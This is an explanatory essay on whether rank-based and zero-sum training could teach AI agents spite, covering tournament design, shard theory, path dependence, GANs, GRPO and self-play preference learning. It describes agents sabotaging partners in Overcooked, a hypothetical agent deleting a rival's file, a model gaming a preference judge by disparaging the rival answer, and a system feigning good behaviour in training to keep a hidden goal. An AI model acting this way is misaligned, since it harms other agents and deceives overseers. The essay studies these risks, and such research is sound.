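A single prize doesn't split into duels like this, because overtaking Blue is worth nothing to Green unless Green also overtakes Red. Players far behind the leader have little reason to attack anyone unless they can do enormous damage. But a single prize does encourage gambling. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Caspar Oesterheld compares a strategy that reliably earns 90 and finishes between tenth and twentieth with one that earns 100 and wins a tenth of the time, but otherwise earns nothing and comes last. The reliable strategy earns nine times as much on average, but the gamble is the better choice if only the top places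 are rewarded.

### Players who cannot change their own place

With fixed prizes, the social weight from earlier sections drops out again, provided the agent weights all rivals equally. The four prizes always add up to 6, so the rivals together get 6 minus the agent's own prize, and the agent's value is

*U* = own prize + *w* × (6 − own prize) = (1 − *w*) × own prize + 6*w*.

As in the duel, all agents with *w* below 1 rank their options in the same order. An agent that dislikes one particular rival may act differently, as may one that cares about its rivals' points as well as their prizes.

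They would differ in the case of Yellow, which has 2 points. If Yellow can't catch Green, it gets 0 whatever it does, but it may still be able to take points from Red and let Blue win. Brandt and colleagues point out that in every ranking game, the player who comes last has nothing to lose by playing differently. If only the winner gets a prize, this is true of all the losers.

Their example is a game in which Alice, Bob and Charlie each decide whether to raise a hand. Alice wins if the number of raised hands is odd, Bob wins if it is two, and Charlie wins if it is zero. In one equilibrium, only Bob raises his hand, so Alice wins. If Bob lowers his hand, Charlie wins, and if Charlie raises his, Bob wins. Neither can win by changing only his own move, but either can make Alice lose.

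Once an agent's final place is settled, a placement reward doesn't favor any action over another, so any habits the agent already has can show. This makes such positions useful for testing. If the agent can tell that its place is settled and keeps attacking, the placement reward doesn't explain the attacks.

Players who are doing well have some of the same freedom. Blue could attack Yellow five times, losing half a point each time, and still finish ahead of Green by 6.5 to 6. The attacks would reduce Blue's reward if it were rewarded for its own points, but they don't affect its placement prize, so training would not discourage them. In practice, an agent seldom knows the final scores in advance, and a wasted half point will sometimes lose it a place. Training would therefore discourage pointless attacks, but only weakly.

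### Tournaments

Researchers often compare strategies in a *round-robin* tournament, where each strategy plays every other. Robert Axelrod's Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which made tit-for-tat famous, worked this way. In principle, the reward should be proportional to the points each strategy earns, but Oesterheld thinks this is impractical because it would pay people merely for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent that might bring the tournament under gambling regulations. Even without prize money, prestige goes to the top places. Axelrod paid no prizes but devoted much of his attention to the top strategies.

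Ranking the entrants gives each one an incentive to use the free, unnoticed 100-point punishment from the previous section, because it might drop the victim below them in the final standings.

Oesterheld argues that the incentive fades as more people enter, since a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a relevant rival. Rewarding players for their lead over the average has the same effect, because the free punishment is worth 100 points to the attacker in a field of two but only about 2.6 in a field of 40. With placement prizes, though, the number of serious rivals matters more than the number of entrants. If only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, perhaps because the others couldn't get their programs to work well, and those two can recognise each other, their matches are effectively zero-sum whatever the size of the field. If they can't recognise each other, they must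 attack everyone or no one. Attacking everyone is better when attacks are free, so anonymity protects players only if attacking loses the attacker points.

His remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Members of Group A play only against members of Group B, and the organisers rank each group separately. A strategy in Group A still benefits from scoring as many points as it can, but its opponents' losses don't improve its rank. This removes the incentive for spite, at least when each match is separate from the others. If the players were agents that learn between matches, an attack on a Group B player might make that player harsher towards everyone in Group A, which could hurt the attacker's rivals.

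The split provides less information about each strategy. With 40 entrants, a round-robin tests each strategy against 39 opponents, but with two groups of 20 it faces only 20 (Oesterheld's post gives 19). Both this loss and the problem the split is meant to solve matter less as the field grows.

Outsiders can also give entrants a reason to be spiteful again by publishing their own rankings, if those rankings come to confer prestige. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run the full round-robin and rank all the entrants. If they publish only the scores, outsiders may compare the two groups' winners, even though they faced different opponents. Publishing only each strategy's distance from the top of its group may not prevent this, because both groups may well contain a program that always defects, and comparing its two results would reveal the offset between the groups. Publishing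 only the order of finish would prevent it, but nobody could then tell a close second from a distant one, and gambling for first place would become more attractive.

Oesterheld likens training agents against one group while scoring them against another to academic peer review, where conferences avoid assigning reviewers to papers that compete with their own. A developer can arrange this more easily than a conference or tournament organiser can, because the developer computes the agent's whole reward and outside prestige doesn't add to it. The split would be an easy way to keep competitive practice without rewarding harm, but it wouldn't remove an inclination to harm opponents that an agent already had.

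### People who compete for rank

Economists have studied the same incentive in people under the name *sabotage*. *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), quotes Edward Lazear's 1989 definition, which covers any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. In the standard model, a contestant's expected payoff is the loser's pay plus the chance of winning times the gap between the two prizes, minus the cost of effort and sabotage. For example, two equally matched workers might compete for a 1,000-dollar bonus. If undermining the other raises a worker's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, it is worth 100 dollars, and it is worthwhile if the effort, the risk of punishment and the trouble of hiding it come to less than that. Doubling the bonus would double the value of the same sabotage.

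People do respond to this incentive. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite numerous laboratory experiments that confirm it, including four papers by Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch, along with field studies from sport. Field evidence outside sport is scarce because hardly anyone records sabotage. Drago and Garvey's 1998 survey of Australian employees is an early exception. It found that people help their colleagues less when their pay depends on relative performance. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat this as evidence of sabotage, since sabotage is the opposite of help. That seems a bit quick, because a selfish worker may stop helping only to spend the time on their own output.

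They also describe Microsoft's system of grading employees against each other. One engineer reported that people openly sabotaged each other's work, and others withheld information so that colleagues wouldn't get ahead. This is an anecdote, but withholding information takes almost no effort, and the incentive analysis predicts the most trouble from that kind of harm.

The survey's finding about who gets sabotaged fits the placement example fairly well. A saboteur has no reason to prefer one rival to another if they are equally strong, but when rivals differ in strength, most sabotage targets the strongest. People who expect sabotage also put in less productive effort, and the best contestants may choose not to enter.

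None of this is evidence that rank-based pay makes people want to hurt others. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which people commit for material gain, from what economists call *nastiness*. In "money-burning" experiments, for example, some people destroy other participants' earnings although they gain nothing by it. A general drive to harm in a machine would look like nastiness. A selfish contestant would sabotage rivals even without wanting to hurt them, and sabotage during a contest doesn't show how the same people treat others afterward.

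The human evidence may also understate how much sabotage the same prizes would produce in machines. Sabotage among people often breaks social norms or the law, and saboteurs risk being caught, which raises *c* in the inequality *c* < *d*/(*n* − 1). An agent in a simulator faces only the disincentives its designers have built in, so *c* may be zero if they have built in none.

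## Arguments about what competitive reward teaches a learner

Payoffs can explain why an agent attacks its rivals during a contest. Whether it keeps attacking once attacks no longer earn reward depends on what it learned from the reward, and researchers disagree about that mostly because they disagree about how learning works.

### Four ways training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk describe four mechanisms that could leave a trained system with a spiteful goal of its own. One is the *commitment device*. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose social weight (the value placed on the other driver's points) is below −2/7 would rather crash than swerve. If the other driver knows this, they swerve, and the spiteful driver gets 7 points, whereas two drivers who both swerve get 6 each. Training based only on points could therefore favour spite.

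This works only if other agents can detect the spite. The Center notes that in economists' models of the process, selection doesn't favour spite or altruism when agents can't observe each other's preferences. There must also be an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and a two-player zero-sum game has none. So commitment may explain how spite arises in games like Chicken, but not in strictly zero-sum ones.

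A system can also learn spite by imitation. If it learns from demonstrations by someone who often retaliates without benefiting, adopting a spiteful goal would let it reproduce them well. Human negotiators are a subtler source because they often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's.

Spite may also come from *other generalization failures*, where a lesson learned for one purpose is applied too widely. The Center gives the example of human revenge, which evolution may have favoured because it deters attackers. Yet people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. In a machine version, agents cooperate because each would punish a single defection for ever. Once they all cooperate, none of them carries out the punishment, so training never discourages its harshness.

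The most important mechanism for contests is spite as a *direct proxy* for reward. A proxy is something that accompanies reward in training and that the learner may come to pursue instead, like the keys in the box-opening game. In the Center's example, a developer selects whichever agent in a group scores highest. Suppose one agent always scores 5, and each of its two rivals is equally likely to score 4 or 6. The agent comes top only when both rivals score 4, which happens a quarter of the time. If it can take 2 points from one rival, it comes top half the time, and if it can take 2 points from both, it always does, even though its own score stays the same. The developer therefore keeps agents because they lowered their rivals' scores, and whatever made them do so is passed on to the next generation.

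The Center extends the idea to any training in which the best move is to harm other players directly, and suggests that including many zero-sum games in training could create pressure towards generalised spite. It offers this as a possibility, without experimental evidence. In a two-player zero-sum game, though, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that seeks its own gain earns the same reward as one that seeks its opponent's loss. Something other than the payoffs must therefore determine which goal the agent learns.

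### How reward shapes a policy

The *shaping account* is the view that reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, and that values form from those computations. Alex Turner set it out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he disputes the common assumption that a trained agent will want reward. He argues that reward is a signal the training procedure uses to change the agent, and that the agent may never think about it.

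A duelling agent's network takes in what is on the screen and gives each possible move a probability. Suppose the agent strikes to the left, the strike lands, and the agent receives a reward. The training procedure then calculates how each of the network's adjustable numbers affected the probability of that strike, and shifts each number in the direction that makes the strike more likely in similar situations. The numbers with the most influence change the most. After many rounds, the parts of the network that made rewarded moves more likely have grown stronger.

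Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this claim as untrue in general, and he now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The correction matters to whether competitive training teaches a drive to harm, because a computation that runs while the agent is winning is not strengthened if it cannot affect the choice of move.

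His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it has no particular reason to press it, because it never acted for the sake of the button. By the same reasoning, training would give a duellist habits of spotting openings and hitting people. An agent that wanted reward itself would lose its reason to hit once hits were no longer rewarded, but a duellist with these habits might carry on.

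*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarises how he and Quintin Pope applied the same idea to people. When a friend smiles at someone's joke, the smile activates the joker's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend. Over time, an influence in favour of friendship forms. Turner and Pope call such an influence a *shard*, and they think particular contexts activate it. A shard formed in duels is therefore close to a context-bound strategy. A general drive to harm would be a shard whose context had widened until almost any other agent activated it.

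Turner later restricted his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of what will happen next. The restricted argument only partly covers AlphaGo and KataGo, because during a game they also search through possible continuations and choose moves by their estimated value. They therefore pursue winning explicitly, whatever habits their networks have.

### Two computations behind the same strike

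Suppose the duellist's designers reward it for lowering its opponent's health, which is shown by a bar on the screen. Its strikes could come from a computation that amounts to "lower this bar in this arena" or from one that amounts to "make others worse off". In training, every strike that lowers the bar also makes the opponent worse off, so agents built on either computation score equally well. Turner makes the same point with a game that rewards the agent only for reaching a goal, which is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

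In the warehouse, where the partner has no health bar, the two computations lead to different behaviour. A small invented model shows what might decide which one the agent ends up with. A *bar signal* is on when a strike would lower the bar, and a *harm signal* is on when a strike would leave another agent worse off. Each signal has a weight that starts at zero. If *s* is the sum of each signal's strength times its weight, the agent strikes with probability

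1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

With every weight at zero, the agent strikes half the time. Whenever a strike earns reward, training raises each weight in proportion to its signal's strength.

If both signals are equally strong, their weights rise together, because both are on for every rewarded strike. When *s* reaches 4, each weight is 2 and the agent strikes 98 per cent of the time. In the warehouse only the harm signal is on, so *s* is 2 and the agent strikes its partner 88 per cent of the time, even though training never rewarded it for hitting anyone without a health bar.

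Now suppose the network barely represents that anyone is worse off, so the harm signal is a tenth as strong as the bar signal. Its weight grows a tenth as fast, and each unit of weight has a tenth of the effect, so it contributes a hundredth as much as the bar signal. This agent strikes its partner 51 per cent of the time, hardly more than before training.

| Training | Strikes in training | Strikes on a warehouse partner |
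|---|---|---|
| One duel, two equally strong signals | 98% | 88% |
| One duel, harm signal a tenth as strong | 98% | 51% |
| One duel, harm signal plus 19 equally strong contest cues | 98% | 55% |
| Twenty contests, each with its own cue, harm signal in all | 98% | 98% |

The simplest argument against a general drive, shown in the third row, is that contest cues accompany every rewarded strike. The arena wall, the countdown, the opponent's stance and the bar each get some of the credit for the reward, so the more such cues there are, the less credit goes to the harm signal.

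The last row may be the best reason to take the Center's word "many" seriously. A cue specific to one of twenty games earns credit in only a twentieth of the rounds, while the harm signal earns it in all of them. Variety therefore reduces the influence of surface features that would otherwise confine the behaviour to particular games. But the twenty games also share other features. If the agent can tell that it is in some kind of contest, and that cue is as strong as the harm signal, the figure drops back to 88 per cent.

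All of these numbers could be wrong for real networks, which can combine signals in ways the model leaves out. An agent could learn to strike only when both the harm signal and a contest cue are on, and it would then treat its warehouse partner exactly as it did before training. Nothing in the duels rules this out. Changing the cues one at a time after training would show which pattern a real network learns.

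### Paying for damage or for wins

Designers can reward the duellist after each hit or only at the end of the match. Suppose it typically lands 12 hits and makes 9 blocks when it wins, and lands 8 hits and makes 6 blocks when it loses. It circles its opponent 30 times either way.

A learner might make 12 hits and 9 blocks in a match it wins, 8 hits and 6 blocks in a match it loses, and circle equally often in both. If each hit earns a point, credited to the move that earned it, hits receive 20 units of credit over the two matches, while blocks and circling receive none. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, and every move in the match is credited with the result, hits receive 12 − 8 = 4, blocks 9 − 6 = 3 and circling 0. Learning from match results is slower, and it strengthens blocking almost as much as hitting.

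On the shaping account, frequent damage rewards should be more likely to leave a lasting readiness to hit. That readiness could be quite narrow, though, because the reward follows one specific event on the screen. A win signal strengthens whatever helps the agent win, which might carry over to contests of every kind. But an agent carrying crates in the warehouse has nobody to beat, unless it mistakes the task for a contest. Rewarding damage dealt minus damage taken falls somewhere in between, because it also rewards blocking.

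These predictions are easy to test by training two otherwise identical agents in the same game, rewarding one for damage and the other for wins, and then putting both in the warehouse.

### Whether the learner represents harm at all

In the invented model, the strength of the harm signal matters a great deal, and it depends on what the learner already understands. Turner thinks training builds most easily on existing concepts. A person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general, while someone with no concept of a large furry animal would presumably learn something narrower.

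He also asks people who expect agents to think about reward why a robot putting rubbish away in a blue room would ever think "putting this away will make the wall blue". The same objection applies to the idea of a general harm drive, because a network that starts from random numbers and sees only pixels has no obvious reason to work out whether another agent is worse off.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a learner has little reason to estimate its opponent's payoff separately, because that payoff is its own with the sign reversed. A second estimate would take up room in the network without improving anything. The opponent's intentions still matter, but the learner can predict them by assuming that the opponent wants whatever is worst for the learner.

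In a ranking contest with three or more players, an agent in second place can't infer from its own position how the leader and the last-place player are doing, so it needs to track each rival separately. Such training gives the learner more reason to represent who is losing, and it also rewards attacks on particular rivals. If competitive training produces a drive to harm opponents in agents trained from scratch, it seems more likely to appear in these contests than in a two-player game like chess.

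The Center accepts that this step could fail. It expects goals based on other agents' preferences to be more likely where those preferences are easy to observe. It would also reconsider its approach if neural networks didn't learn such goals even after extensive training in games that mix cooperation and conflict. Researchers could test for these goals by checking whether activity inside an agent's network tracks a partner's losses in settings where those losses don't mirror the agent's own gains.

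Language models have already learned about harm from human writing, so their harm signal may be strong from the first match. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. The shaping account seems to make a broad lesson more plausible for these models, because they already have the broad concept and reward only has to connect it to action. Training language models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has in some cases made them misbehave much more widely, a result called emergent misalignment.

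In 2023, a reader commenting on the Center's report found the human example relevant to AI, but added that the analogy holds only if training includes a phase of competition between agents, which language-model training did not have at the time. Some language-model training now includes one. *SPIRAL* used self-play on a zero-sum game in 2025. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) treats social language games as two-player zero-sum contests, typically scored 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *GameSmith* (2026) is about scaling up zero-sum self-play with synthesised games, which brings training closer to the "many games" condition. These research projects don't show that companies train widely used chatbots this way.

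### Whether an early habit survives later training

Developers usually keep training a system after any contest phase, so a drive to harm opponents would have to survive that later training. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes high from low *path dependence*. When it is high, training runs can produce very different models depending on the route each one takes. When it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

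There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. Several copies of the language model BERT received further training on identical data, yet some handled new material in the same way and others completely differently. Reinforcement learning is notorious for such variation, since the same setup can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. Evidence for low path dependence comes from *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic does poorly on new problems for a very long time and then learns the exact algorithm. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible.

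*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes what to expect from training with high or low path dependence. If path dependence is high, the parts of a network that form early are never deleted outright, so a test halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. If it is low, efficient new parts often replace clumsy old ones, and a trait that looked stable can vanish late in training. The post is mostly neutral between the two and lists questions that experiments could answer, such as how much models differ between runs and how well a half-trained model predicts the final one. Its readers suggested that path dependence might vary from one training process to another, in which case developers might be able to choose how much they get.

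Suppose the duellist next trains in the warehouse. If it can hit its partner there, and each hit leaves it with fewer crates, it should learn to hit less whether path dependence is high or low. The predictions differ if it never gets an opportunity to hit anyone during warehouse training, because nothing then discourages the old habit. With high path dependence, the habit should still be there when an opportunity comes. With low path dependence, training should produce the simplest policy that carries crates well, without a leftover urge to hit people, since the task doesn't require one.

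Low path dependence is less reassuring if the contests continue alongside the warehouse work. The final model then learns the simplest rule that fits all its training, and which rule is simplest for a network can be surprising. Hubinger describes a model trained to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it always goes by colour, though shape would have fitted the training data equally well. Whether a network finds "lower this bar" or "make others worse off" simpler probably differs between a small game-playing network and a large language model, and argument alone is unlikely to settle the question.

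Varied training can remove some of the ambiguity. In the game CoinRun, an agent trained to fetch a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the level learned to run to the right instead. Hubinger points out that moving the coin solves that problem. The equivalent for the duellist would be a sparring mode in which emptying the bar does the partner no harm, together with tasks where the agent can hurt a partner who has no bar. But a capable enough system might understand exactly what its trainers want and behave well only to get through training, and then neither the warehouse nor a test modelled on it would reveal the drive.

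### From early drives to final goals

The longest-term worry is that a capable system will reflect on its own motives and settle on a fixed set of goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a high path-dependence scenario in which a system first acquires a collection of proxy motives, such as "harm other agents under such-and-such circumstances". These later become a fairly coherent goal. The system then understands training well enough to seek high reward so that it will be deployed with that goal intact. Preventing spite in this scenario requires predicting both which motives a given kind of training produces and how they will combine.

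Nate Soares, a critic of shard theory, thinks it is hopeless to predict how an AI's drives will finally combine with present knowledge. His *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* responds to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. Soares expects such an AI to pick up many related drives too, perhaps towards glittering things or being near diamonds. He thinks small differences in how it resolves its internal conflicts can change which drives win when it starts to reflect.

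In one of Soares's examples, a person greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but we can't infer from that which feeling will remain after the person has thought it over. An agent that came out of thousands of contests with a strong urge to beat people could likewise drop the urge on reflection. By the same reasoning, an agent with only a faint hostile streak might build its final goals around it.

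Turner replies, in the comments under Soares's post, that an agent's drives influence how it revises itself. An agent that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to more diamonds will reject a plan to adopt goals that produce none. He therefore expects a strong diamond drive at the time of reflection to shape the outcome. A dominant harm drive would persist in the same way, since an agent that wants others to lose would see that becoming kinder leads to others losing less often. The argument is weaker if the drive is one among many, as shard theory predicts. In a later note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner says it is extremely hard to get an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds. A machine devoted wholly to harm should be about as hard to produce by accident.

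The Center considers this debate too undeveloped to support strong conclusions, which seems right. Experiments on existing systems can examine whether contests produce hostile habits and whether those habits survive further training. How a much more capable system would reconcile its motives is harder to study, because it isn't clear that today's systems do anything comparable.

### Changing the training

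The Center proposes several changes that might reduce spite. Developers could add some reward for benefiting other agents, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them, or select agents by absolute rather than relative performance. They could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that build the same skills, and remove games like Chicken. Where a system learns from people, developers could tell the demonstrators how to behave in multi-agent situations and filter out spiteful examples.

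Some of these changes do nothing in two-player zero-sum games, which cause the most concern. In these games, a bonus worth half the opponent's payoff, equivalent to a social weight of 0.5, doesn't change the best way to play. Rewarding the agent's own payoff instead of its lead over the opponent only halves the reward. Both changes matter only where the players can gain or lose together, or where a developer picks winners from a larger group. In a two-player zero-sum game, the developer has to change the game or add other kinds of training around it.

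On the shaping account, adding other training could be effective if it includes situations where harming others isn't rewarded. In the invented model, a few warehouse sessions in which strikes lose reward would lower the weight on the harm signal without changing the weight on the bar signal, and the agent could keep winning duels. Whether a real network would separate the two signals so neatly is another empirical question.

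Spite is hard to penalise because it can look just like justified punishment, and the Center wants agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes. Penalising every costly punishment might produce agents that others can cheat without fear of retaliation. For the same reason, other agents might offer worse deals to a system they believe is less spiteful. The Center expects this effect to be fairly small, since other agents often won't know how the system was trained or won't adjust to it. It judges spite reduction moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

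Developers also have a practical reason to resist the Center's changes, because competitive training produces strong systems. The Center acknowledges that it must show its changes don't make systems significantly less capable. It makes an exception for schemes that use competition to keep AI systems honest, such as debate, where replacing the zero-sum game could remove the safety benefit as well as the spite.

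## Zero-sum objectives with nobody to harm

If a developer worried that zero-sum training makes AI systems spiteful and searched the training objectives for minus signs, much of what they found would be harmless. Engineers often write an objective as a contest against an "opponent" that is part of the training process, and the only way to beat that opponent may be to do the job better.

### Counterfeiters and police

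A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that together learn to produce realistic images or other data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared one network, the generator *G*, to counterfeiters and the other, the discriminator *D*, to police. The generator turns random numbers *z* into images. The discriminator looks at an image *x* and estimates the probability *D*(*x*) that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following value and the generator to lower it:

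*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over generated images.

Suppose that half the real images show cats and half show dogs, while the generator draws both perfectly but makes 80 per cent of its images cats. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best discriminator calculates the chance that an image is real by dividing its frequency among real images by the sum of its frequencies among real and generated images. This gives a cat a 0.5/1.3 = 38 per cent chance of being real and a dog 0.5/0.7 = 71 per cent, and *V* is −1.28. Because the discriminator scores dogs higher, training pushes the generator to draw more of them. Once it draws half of each, the discriminator gives every image 50 per cent and *V* is at its lowest, −log 4 or −1.39.

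Nobody is worse off when the generator has lowered the payoff of its opponent, the discriminator, as far as it can go. That payoff, *V*, measures how far the generated images are from the real ones, and the developer uses it to make the generated images better. *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) derives a similar result for a newer design with two discriminators.

The minus sign that makes the game zero-sum is also optional. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images so confidently that the generator gets almost no guidance. Engineers therefore often train the generator to raise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead. Goodfellow and colleagues note that this leads to the same end point. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the game is then no longer zero-sum. The change removes whatever lesson a zero-sum objective might teach, but the generator's task stays the same.

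### An opponent made of pixels

Changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give it the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, protected classifiers by training them on the most damaging change to each image. They look for the network settings θ that minimise

the average over images of: the largest *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) for any allowed δ,

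where *L* measures how wrong the network is about the correct label *y*, and δ is a change to the pixels of image *x*, usually with a small limit per pixel. Since one side minimises what the other maximises, the objective describes a zero-sum game.

The opponent, δ, is a list of numbers. A search routine finds it by repeatedly nudging the pixels in whatever direction increases *L*, and training discards it after each step. For a very simple classifier, we can calculate the worst δ without a search. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and labels the image a cat if the total is positive. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel can change by up to 0.02, the worst possible change lowers a cat's total by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Training against this opponent therefore penalizes large weights, much like the penalties statisticians use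 to keep their models simple.

A real attacker might try to fool the finished classifier and could lose something by failing. But the classifier defeats the attacker by labelling the image correctly, which is what it should do for everyone else.

### Answers that people prefer

Developers also train language models on objectives of this kind. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that gives each answer a score, and train the language model to score highly. A single score can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three types of people and three answers. The second answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second.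 If one type of person is slightly rarer than the others, the usual method gives everyone the same answer, and a tiny change in the population can switch which answer that is.

Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no other policy beats, which in this example mixes the three answers almost equally. When two policies are compared, the first policy's payoff is the probability *P* that a person prefers its answer, and the second's is 1 − *P*. The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

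In training, the language model and a rival each answer the same prompt, and the reward is a preference model's estimate of *P*. The rival can be a blend of the current model and the model before training, or a running average of past versions. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's previous version as the rival.

Researchers are still developing these methods. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) and *S-SPPO* (2026) both treat preference learning as a two-player game with a constant total payoff, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) adds more players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the approach is harder to optimise than ordinary human-feedback training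 because the developer has to solve for two sides at once.

The payoffs look like those of the duel, but the available moves are different. Suppose each answer has a quality, and people prefer the model's answer with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(own quality − rival's quality))).

If the model's answer has quality 2 and the rival's has quality 1, the model wins 73 per cent of the time. Raising its own quality to 3 or lowering the rival's to 0 would increase that to 88 per cent. In a duel, an agent could do either. Here the rival writes its answer separately, so the model can only improve its own.

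There may be a loophole. The preference model reads both answers together, so an answer could include a sentence warning that the other one is full of errors. If this worked, the model would have a way to lower its rival's score, and training would reward it for doing so. The rival is an old copy with nothing at stake, but the habit could matter if the model later competed with a person. A reward model that scores each answer alone leaves no such opening. (In debate, where attacking the other side's argument is part of the job, the opening is there by design.)

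### Answers scored against their siblings

*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, looks even more like a ranking contest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the company DeepSeek later used group-relative training at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *OR Else* (2026). *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies GRPO to a language model that plays Go, calls the method widely used.

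The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. An answer's *advantage* is

(own score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

where the standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Here are the advantages for four answers to a maths problem, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

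| Scores | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none |

In the last row, the formula would divide zero by zero. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a GRPO variant, sets the advantage to 0 in that case.

The advantages in each group add up to zero, and a right answer gets a smaller advantage when other answers in its group are right too. The numerator of the formula equals (*n* − 1)/*n* times the lead over the average rival, a reward discussed earlier for contests with *n* players. In those contests, a player could raise its reward by attacking a rival to lower the rival's score. But the language model writes its answers independently, so no answer can change another's score or gain by attacking it.

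*CoRPO* (2025) and *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) both treat the group average as an estimate of the score the model can expect on a prompt. On average, subtracting the siblings' scores has no effect on what the model learns, because the siblings don't depend on the answer. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO pushes the model in the same direction as rewarding each answer for its own score, but only (*n* − 1)/*n* as far. With four answers, the formula appears to put a social weight of −1/3 on each sibling, but the training has the effect of a social weight of zero. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, but still gives no answer a way to hurt another.

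Relative scoring has drawbacks. If four poor answers score 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the best of them gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get. *CoRPO* criticizes GRPO for comparing answers with sampled peers instead of judging whether they are correct. Developers may have good reason to change the method, but these drawbacks don't involve spite.

The argument depends on the developer keeping the attempts separate. Suppose four coding agents work on the same task in a shared workspace and all are about to succeed, so each would get an advantage of 0. If one agent deletes a file that another needs, the other agent fails and the first agent's advantage rises to 0.58. The formula now rewards harm because one agent's actions can lower another's score.

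### A partner who can lose

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a training objective subtracts a real partner's score. It mostly uses cooperative games, in which the players share one reward. In one of them, Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soup.

*Adversarial diversity* aims to produce AI cooks with different styles. It rewards each cook for scoring well with a copy of itself and badly with the other cooks, on the theory that two styles must be different if each works with its own copy but they fail together. The cooks found an easier way to score badly with each other, which was to stand in front of the plate dispenser so that their partner couldn't finish a dish. They scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other. Cooks trained with CoMeDi, an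 earlier attempt to prevent this, scored 220 with their own copies and 2 with each other.

Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, because an agent acts against its own incentive in the underlying game. In one small example, a player chooses between an action that scores 1 with its usual partner and 0 with a stranger, and another that scores 0.9 and −1. The second action is worse with either partner, but adversarial diversity chooses it. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) found the same behaviour in a simpler environment, where an agent could ruin a match by leaving the playing area. Agents trained with the paper's method did this less often with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with CoMeDi or another earlier method.

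*Rational policy gradient* allows an agent to adopt a strategy only if it is the best reply to some possible partner, which rules out standing in front of the dispenser. To enforce this, Lauffer and colleagues train each agent mainly to maximise its own reward alongside a partner called the *manipulator*. The manipulator has the adversarial objective, and it plays in ways that lead the agent to learn strategies that work badly with the other agents. They discard the manipulators after training. With this change, the cooks scored 240 with each other as well as with their own copies. The kitchen had allowed very little real variety, and the earlier low scores had come from sabotage.

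The experiment shows that agents quickly learn to hurt a partner when an objective rewards it and an easy method is available, even if the game itself gives them no reason to. It doesn't show hostility spreading to situations where it earns no reward, because training rewarded these cooks for blocking their partners. Even the saboteurs worked well with copies of themselves.

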